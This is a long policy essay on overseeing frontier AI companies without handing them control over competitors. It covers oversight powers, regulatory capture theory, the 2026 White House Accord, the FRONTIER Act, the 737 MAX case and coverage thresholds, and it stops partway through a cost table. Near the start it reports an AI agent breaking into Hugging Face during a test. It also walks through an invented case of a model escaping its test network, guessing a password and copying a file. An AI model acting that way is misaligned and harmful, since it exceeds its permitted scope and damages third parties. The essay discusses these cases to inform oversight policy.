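# Independent oversight of frontier AI companies without giving regulated firms control over who may build what

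## What outside oversight is for, and two ways it can fail

Independent oversight of frontier AI means that people outside the companies building the most capable AI systems check how those companies test, guard and release them. The overseers may be government officials, private auditors, or private bodies licensed by the government to do the checking. They are meant to give the public and lawmakers a reason to trust a system beyond its maker's word. For now, the makers do much of the checking themselves, which leaves the developer, in the words of Business Standard's *US AI accord*, "as both the creator and primary assessor of its technology".

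In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction.) The break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI, and in September six companies signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump. Neither the bills nor the accord settles how outsiders can make frontier AI companies explain and repair their failures without giving those companies control over who else may build AI.

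### Basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. During training, the company runs vast amounts of data through a model to set its internal numbers, known as weights. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, one of the July bills sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for companies above certain levels of revenue and spending.

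A *safety framework* is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. For example, if a model can give a chemistry student working directions for making a nerve agent, the rules might bar its release until testers can no longer get them from it.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might put a model in a copy of a bank's network and see whether it can reach the customer records. They learn something about the model, but very little about whether its owner will act on the result.

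An *audit* is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. If a safety framework promises that two people approve every copy of a model's weights, an auditor checks the access records for copies with only one approval. For AI, the standard is often missing. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued on a Washington panel in December 2026 that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

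An *investigation* starts from an event and works back to its causes. If an AI system wiped a hospital's appointment records, investigators would read the logs, interview the engineers and reconstruct the hour before the deletion. A company can pass its audit in the same month that something goes badly wrong if the audit standard didn't cover the part that failed.

*Regulation* is a set of rules with the force of law and an authority that can punish breaches, such as a statute that fines a developer for every day it conceals a serious incident. Even a sincere promise by a developer to publish its incidents is not regulation, because it lacks the force of law.

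### Four powers

People debating AI oversight often fail to distinguish four powers that lawmakers could grant separately: to inspect a company, to demand an explanation, to order a fix, and to forbid an activity. A hypothetical case shows how they differ.

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its new model can hack. Staff give the model a mock network of ten machines and tell it to find their flaws and touch nothing else. An engineer has left an internet connection open. The model finds the connection, guesses the password to a real supplier's server, copies a file and goes back to the exercise. Staff notice two days later. Nobody has been harmed, the supplier doesn't know about it, and the company plans to release the model in six weeks.

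Inspectors with the power to look inside the company can read the test logs, the instructions staff gave the model and the network settings, and they can talk to the engineers without a manager present. They might discover that the model had crossed the same boundary twice before and that nobody had checked. Without this power, they know only what the company chooses to tell them, which in this case may be nothing.

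But logs seldom record why things happened. An overseer who can demand an explanation sets a deadline for the company to say in writing why the connection was open, why the alarm took two days, who knew about the earlier crossings, and why the release date has not moved. An overseer who can ask questions but cannot see the logs will mostly receive carefully worded answers, with little means of checking them.

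An overseer with the power to order repairs can make the company close the connection, tell the supplier, install a cut-off that halts any test once traffic leaves the mock network, and rerun the test while an inspector watches. The company still decides whether to release the model in six weeks and whether to train a bigger one afterwards.

The overseer takes over those decisions only if it has the power to forbid. It can then bar the company from releasing a model, using it internally, or training its successor. The authority to make such a decision is a *decision right*, and lawmakers can transfer it in very different ways. An *emergency order* restricts one model or one developer for a limited time because of an imminent danger, so it affects a company that already has a dangerous model. Under *prior approval*, also known as licensing of models, nobody may train or release a model of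 a given kind until an authority permits it. This affects every company that wants such a model, including newly founded ones.

Several 2026 bills would create powers to forbid the development or operation of AI systems. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after certain incidents. The invented case would probably escape the bill because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a staged attack by testers), and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its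 risks, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

The morning after the invented break-in, an overseer could inspect the company, demand an explanation and order a repair without deciding who may build models or limiting a rival start-up's freedom to train them. Some repair orders, however, could amount to bans. A company can rerun a test with a working cut-off in a week or so, but nobody may know how to retrain the model so that it never leaves its permitted scope. Ordering the company to do that before release would then in effect ban the release. Lawmakers who want repairs without prohibition therefore have to settle which repairs an overseer may order, and what happens to a company that tries and fails.

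### How oversight goes wrong

An overseer can come to serve the firm it oversees, even without a bribe. This is known as *regulatory capture*. In the invented case, suppose the company picked its own auditor, pays the fee and will decide in the spring whether to renew the contract. The auditor describes the break-in as a contained testing anomaly and marks the repair as under way. A year later, the repair is still unfinished. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that lawmakers in his state were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

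Oversight can also give *incumbents*, the developers already among the leaders when a rule is made, influence over their rivals. Suppose that after the break-in a regulator asks the largest companies how to run a hacking test safely. They describe what they already have, a separate data centre with no outside connection and forty people to watch it, and the regulator turns that description into a rule. The rule may be good engineering, but it would put a company of thirty people out of business, even though no official decided to exclude it. More directly, a regulator could seat the incumbents' engineers on the panel that votes on whether a newcomer's model may go on sale.

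Something like the first step of that story happened in August 2026, when the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy that the government was keeping its rulebook private. Attending a meeting is far from having control over competitors, and officials need to consult people who know the technology. But a firm that cannot read the draft rules cannot work out what they will cost, or object to a requirement that happens to favor a larger rival.

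Measures against one of these failures can make the other worse, because the people who know frontier models best mostly work for the firms that build them. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and a rulebook prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. A legislator who fears capture might bar the overseer from hiring industry staff, taking industry money or asking industry for advice. The overseer is then independent but does not know which logs to request, and its inspectors have to accept the company's account of what the logs mean, so the company regains influence over the oversight. A legislator who fears ignorance more will borrow engineers from the leading firms and ask those firms to draft the standards, which puts them in the best position to harm new competitors.

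Congress has the same dependence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, which will draw on its members' contacts in industry, as well as in government and the intelligence agencies, to assess the causes of AI failures.

Efforts to keep incumbents from turning the rules on their rivals can also weaken oversight. A legislature might exempt smaller firms and deny the overseer any power to stop a model, but a large company can wait out an overseer that weak. If the legislature instead lets the overseer approve or refuse every model, influence over the overseer becomes very valuable to the incumbents, who have the resources to pursue it. The conflict is sharper for some powers than for others. An engineer on loan from a competitor who helps to read the logs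 of the invented break-in might carry off a trade secret, but she could do far more harm if she had a vote on whether the model may exist.

### The White House Accord

Two American documents from 2026 show these choices in practice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page statement that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Its name matches an executive order of the same day that, Business Standard reported, directed the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

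The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The areas of concern include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces.
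2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees to it that the company makes the repairs.

All of this is voluntary. As the National Law Review notes, the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it, and the signatories left open who qualifies as an independent auditor and whether anyone must publish the results. The company staffs the monitoring and the internal team, designates the board committee and picks the auditor, so outsiders can only inspect, and only when the company invites them.

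The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the text allows for Congress or regulators to turn the four steps into law later. If Congress did that and also adopted the companies' standards, six firms would have drafted the rules for competitors who were not at the meetings.

The Accord now has deadlines. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company would also aim to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies, although it was xAI that had signed in September.

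### The FRONTIER Act

The other document is a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin joined them. The sponsors developed it from a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office, in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, described its purpose as a single national framework for the most advanced models, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. Franklin argued that the bill would reach only a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone.

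In the July version, outside auditors would examine the larger developers, and the very largest would also have to retain an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. Developers would have to report serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, and the power to order repairs would come mostly from the conditions for lifting that order. The sponsors' summary includes no prior-approval requirement.

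The bill has moved slowly. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). H.R. 9925 had eleven cosponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring.

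The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on the subjects it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan's revised summary of 19 November described a bill that would let state laws stand if they were more protective, but that she had not released the new text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would reportedly also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

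Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress sits, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The provisions it describes, including $100 million a year for a Commerce Department standards centre, are not in the sponsors' summary of H.R. 9925 and seem to belong to the wider June draft. Two of the three speakers on the December panel doubted that any comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats hold at least 259 seats.

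## How overseers come to serve the firms they oversee

Frontier AI companies will have strong reasons to influence the decisions of any overseer Congress sets up for them. Scholars have studied such influence for decades in older industries such as trucking, oil and aviation. They disagree about what enables firms to sway regulators and how often firms succeed.

### Large gains for a few, small costs for everyone

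George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

Stigler argues that a government can help an industry by paying it a subsidy, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. A subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so an industry will often prefer control over entry. By the time Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Truckers were by then filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, yet the number of carriers in operation had fallen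 from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959.

Voters far outnumber the people in any industry, so Stigler had to explain why they put up with policies that favour an industry at their expense. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Spread over some 200 million people, that is about $25 each, too little to make it worth learning how import quotas work. The quota could be worth millions to a single refiner, so refiners learn the details, give money to campaigns and hire lobbyists. A member of Congress who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies and gains few votes, because the people she protected hardly notice.

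Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, states where farmers owned many trucks set looser weight limits for them, and states where trucks competed most directly with railways set stricter ones, much as his theory predicts. He then tried to predict when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, using the size of each occupation and its concentration in cities. More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

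The oil quotas also suggest that regulation doesn't always favour the biggest firms. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have political weight too. Under Stigler's theory, the firms that do badly are those that don't exist yet, because they have no lobbyists.

### What the regulator knows and Congress does not

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, put an agency between Congress and the firm and asked what the agency could sell. In their model a firm's cost is *C = β − e*, where *β* is its cost if it makes no effort to reduce it and *e* is that effort. Congress sees the final cost but not *β* or *e*, so an efficient firm, with a low *β*, can pass as an inefficient one and make less effort.

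In the model, *ψ(e)* is the burden of making effort *e*, and *Δβ* is the difference in *β* between the two types of firm. If the contract requires effort *e* from an inefficient firm, an efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient can reach the same final cost with *Δβ* less effort. It gains *ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)*, which economists call its information rent.

Congress relies on the agency to find out whether the firm is efficient. When the agency does find out, it can either show Congress the evidence or claim to have found nothing. If the agency hides evidence that the firm is efficient, the firm keeps its rent, the extra profit it earns because Congress doesn't know how efficient it is. The firm therefore has a reason to offer the agency favours worth up to that amount, such as a well-paid job later on. Congress can reward the agency for producing evidence. It can also shrink the rent by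 demanding less effort and covering more of the firm's costs, which reduces how much the firm would offer the agency but also gives it less reason to keep its costs down.

The same logic would apply to an inspector who discovers that a developer could repair a dangerous fault in two weeks, when it has told Congress that it needs six months. The company would pay to keep her discovery quiet.

On this account, a group that gains from keeping Congress ignorant has more power than a group that gains from informing it, because the agency's discretion lies in what it can conceal. In the working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole rejected the simpler view that the group willing to pay most captures the regulator. Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners and wanted to change their political support and how they were rewarded. Laffont and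 Tirole would instead reduce what the industry stands to gain from the agency's decisions, which for AI counts against prior approval.

### Capture or agreement?

Both theories make capture easy to suspect. Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2013) tried to make it harder to allege without proof. Their definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, and that the industry's own intent and action cause the move.

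The public interest is the weakest part of this definition, since people disagree about what it is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring capture against the statute, so that an agency is captured to the extent that special interests have pulled its policy away from what Congress enacted. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

Suppose an AI regulator proposes that developers report serious incidents within 24 hours, the companies ask for 72, and the regulator adopts 72 in the final rule. This alone doesn't show capture, because the regulator's engineers may have found that reports written in the first day are mostly guesses. Now suppose the engineers had recommended 24 hours, and a senior official had overruled them without giving a reason after a private meeting with the companies. If the same thing had happened with three other rules, the case for capture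 would be much stronger. An investigator would still have to ask what the official would have decided without the meeting.

### Two studies of AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts. They took place in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the EU enforced any rules on general-purpose AI. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

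Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Industry influence on academia came up in ten, information management in nine, and the status of industry figures and industry influence on the media in seven each. Even so, most interviewees did not consider US AI policy captured. They mainly feared that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought that developers did not yet have enough of a business to bother doing this, and another thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

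Answers from seventeen hand-picked experts who were prompted with a list can show which kinds of influence informed people worry about, but not how common each kind is. In early 2024, the experts also had no working AI regulator to observe and were describing a debate about future rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two members of the team then read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations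 on the EU's AI Act.

They counted 249 instances. Apart from shaping public debate, the most frequent category was evasion of law, mainly disregard of existing laws (17%) and contentious readings of them (14%). The laws covered copyright, privacy, labour and competition. Forty-nine articles also contained an argument that served to justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

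The numbers depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters stories. The readers also disagreed a good deal at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Some of what they counted would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. Training a model on pirated books, for example, may break the law but would not count as capture, because it does not turn a regulator away from its purpose.

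### The channels of influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to regulatory capture partly because developers know more than regulators, the field changes rapidly, and resources are concentrated. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article by Hatheway (2026), reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, receives computing credits from labs it works with. A developer could stop cooperating with either organization, though none of this proves that their findings are biased.

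If an overseer depended on companies for information, its reports would repeat company figures that nobody outside had reproduced, and its conclusions would change when a whistleblower supplied different figures. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have the statistics and the government does not.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for a related pattern, in which firms swamp an agency with technical material. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Firms therefore don't seem to gain influence by citing more evidence in their public comments. The study doesn't show what firms supply in private briefings, where they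 may tell an agency about test results that nobody else has.

Job moves are easier to see. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of officials moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. Companies have also paid for technical staff in Congress. But counting moves reveals little about whether they affected decisions. An official who hopes for a job may go easy on a firm, or may be tough on it to seem worth hiring. Better evidence would be that an official's decisions became more lenient in the months before a job offer, while the decisions of colleagues with similar cases did not.

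Research funding can influence an overseer indirectly, through the experts it consults. University researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, and the company can favour projects that are useful to it. The former staffer pointed out that a firm can support academics who already agree with it, so that their work reaches more people. The firm need not change anyone's mind. One would expect funded and unfunded researchers to reach different answers to the same question, or almost no one to study some questions. The second pattern is harder to detect, because there are few or no papers to compare.

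Lobbying leaves more records. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. They add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. A draft rule that changes to match a company's private request, with no reason in the public record, is a sign of undue influence. An agency's attention to a comment is weak evidence of influence on its own. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them.

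The last channel is a shared outlook, which can develop without any favours. Officials and executives may attend the same events and come to agree on who counts as an expert. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described executives who told policymakers that only people who build AI understand it, and that those people are not afraid of it. An overseer influenced in this way would be lenient even with companies that had never contacted it, and would dismiss critics because of where they work, without checking their claims. This influence fits Carpenter and Moss's definition poorly, because the industry may not have intended it. It is also hard to counter, and many of the interviewees considered targeted remedies unworkable. Private auditors are open to the same influences, as credit rating agencies were when they rated the bonds of the firms that paid them.

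### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before airlines may fly it, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. About 1,500 Boeing employees reviewed designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

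The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first designed the software to act only in unusual conditions at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS.

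The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported possible undue pressure. MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

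The FAA had always left the decision on pilot training to its own specialists, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists about the software. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Although the FAA made the decision itself, it got it wrong because it depended on Boeing for the facts.

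But an agency can be deceived without being captured. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, so delegation alone is not capture by Carpenter's standard. The committee's report contains better evidence of capture. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to them. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked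 the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

Congress kept delegation. Acting FAA head Daniel Elwell had told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even then, the engineers who designed a new aircraft would still have had much of the detailed knowledge of it. The FAA can take back individual tasks. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it allowed the company to issue them again in alternate weeks.

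### The case against seeing capture everywhere

Some scholars think that critics diagnose capture far too readily. In the conclusion to the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter wrote that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy their regulators and build barriers to entry. Their book devotes a section to misdiagnosed capture and to regulators that succeeded. Claims of capture can also serve particular interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that warn of capture, and cite a study of Boston's ride-for-hire trade, where talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

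A firm may also support a rule because the rule is sound. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that some AI companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. Another suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that their competitors would have to bear the same costs. Either motive can lead a company to endorse the same rule, so an overseer can learn very little from the endorsement. An overseer can learn more by asking whether the rule would also burden the company, and whether people with no stake in it would defend it on the evidence.

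Excluding industry can also harm oversight by depriving overseers of expertise. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. The staffer also thought that technical advisers make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, perhaps because they bring industry's preferences with them or because they spot proposals that would not work. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and civil society, with funding that does not come from the companies. This is slow and expensive, as Elwell's estimate for aviation suggests, but it would give overseers some way to check what industry tells them.

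## Which developers are covered, and what the rules cost a newcomer

An overseer with few experts can examine only a few companies closely, so lawmakers have to decide which ones. They can go by the computing power used to train a model, by what tests show the model can do, or by the size of the company. Each criterion will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless firms, and competitors will disagree about which is fairest.

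### Computing power and measured capability

A computing threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For several years that number was a good rough guide to capability, because developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because companies needed huge amounts of scarce chips and electricity, which officials could track, and because the known relationship between scale and performance let officials predict roughly what the next model could do.

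In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more computing time per question, and that computing does not count as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations proposed in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill.

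Operations are also hard to count, because training runs fail and restart, and developers use one model to generate training data for another. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a version it abandons and 7 × 10²⁵ on the one it releases. The released version alone is well under the threshold, but if the abandoned work counts, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from oversight. It also recommends counting the "teacher" model when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

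A capability threshold would target dangerous models directly. A law might apply, for example, to any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, whatever the model's size. But researchers still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. Officials could run the tests themselves, but they would need access to models from companies the law doesn't yet cover.

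The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can extend the duties to a model below that threshold.

### The case for regulating large companies

Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would base coverage on the company instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

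They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies, because one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines product by product, because a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. A widely used AI system resembles the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

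Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also connect a capable agent that lacks information about pathogens to a weaker model that can supply it. A rule that applies to one model at a time would miss all of these risks. It would also require a definition of a "new" model, even though developers constantly adjust and combine the ones they have. An overseer of the whole company could instead ask regularly what new abilities the company has found in any of its systems.

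A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting into units that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may still leave a gap. It adds up the figures of a developer and its affiliates, but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly.

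The more serious objection is that danger may spread to small companies. If a firm well behind the frontier can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They concede that they don't have "any very good answer" for everyone else. They consider separate rules for a second group of firms, which would work only while that group stayed small, and restrictions on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

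The proposal therefore works best for choosing which companies need close, continuing supervision. Lawmakers cannot rely on it alone to decide which developers to regulate unless they are confident that seriously dangerous AI systems will stay expensive to build.

### The thresholds in law and in bills

Most frontier AI laws and codes ask for similar things, such as published safety plans and risk assessments, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they differ on what to govern.

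| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Model threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed, under revision | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All figures cover 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Over $100 million in training computation at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
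| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least $500 million annual revenue for the heaviest duties |
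| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | None |

Illinois has gone further than the other states on auditing. Its law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Utah's bill failed after the White House told state senators it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

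The FRONTIER Act is the kind of hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. It covers a company once the company trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company must then publish a report with each new model it releases and notify the government of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and regularly submit summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A very large developer must do all of this and retain an independent verification organization.

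Some of the weakness of computing thresholds remains even for the largest companies. The bill requires a developer's safety framework to cover each of its *frontier* models, and it does not mention the computing that went into a teacher model. A small but capable model like o1-mini could therefore fall outside its own developer's framework.

The sponsors changed which companies count as large developers over the summer. The June draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Under the July bill, a company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years also counts as large, though it would not have in June. A company with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending no longer does.

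### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A firm with one frontier model needs a safety framework, a secure place for auditors to work, and staff to answer their questions, much as a firm with five does.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that all this costs $20 million over three years. The same bill weighs very differently on three companies:

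| Revenue over three years | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% |
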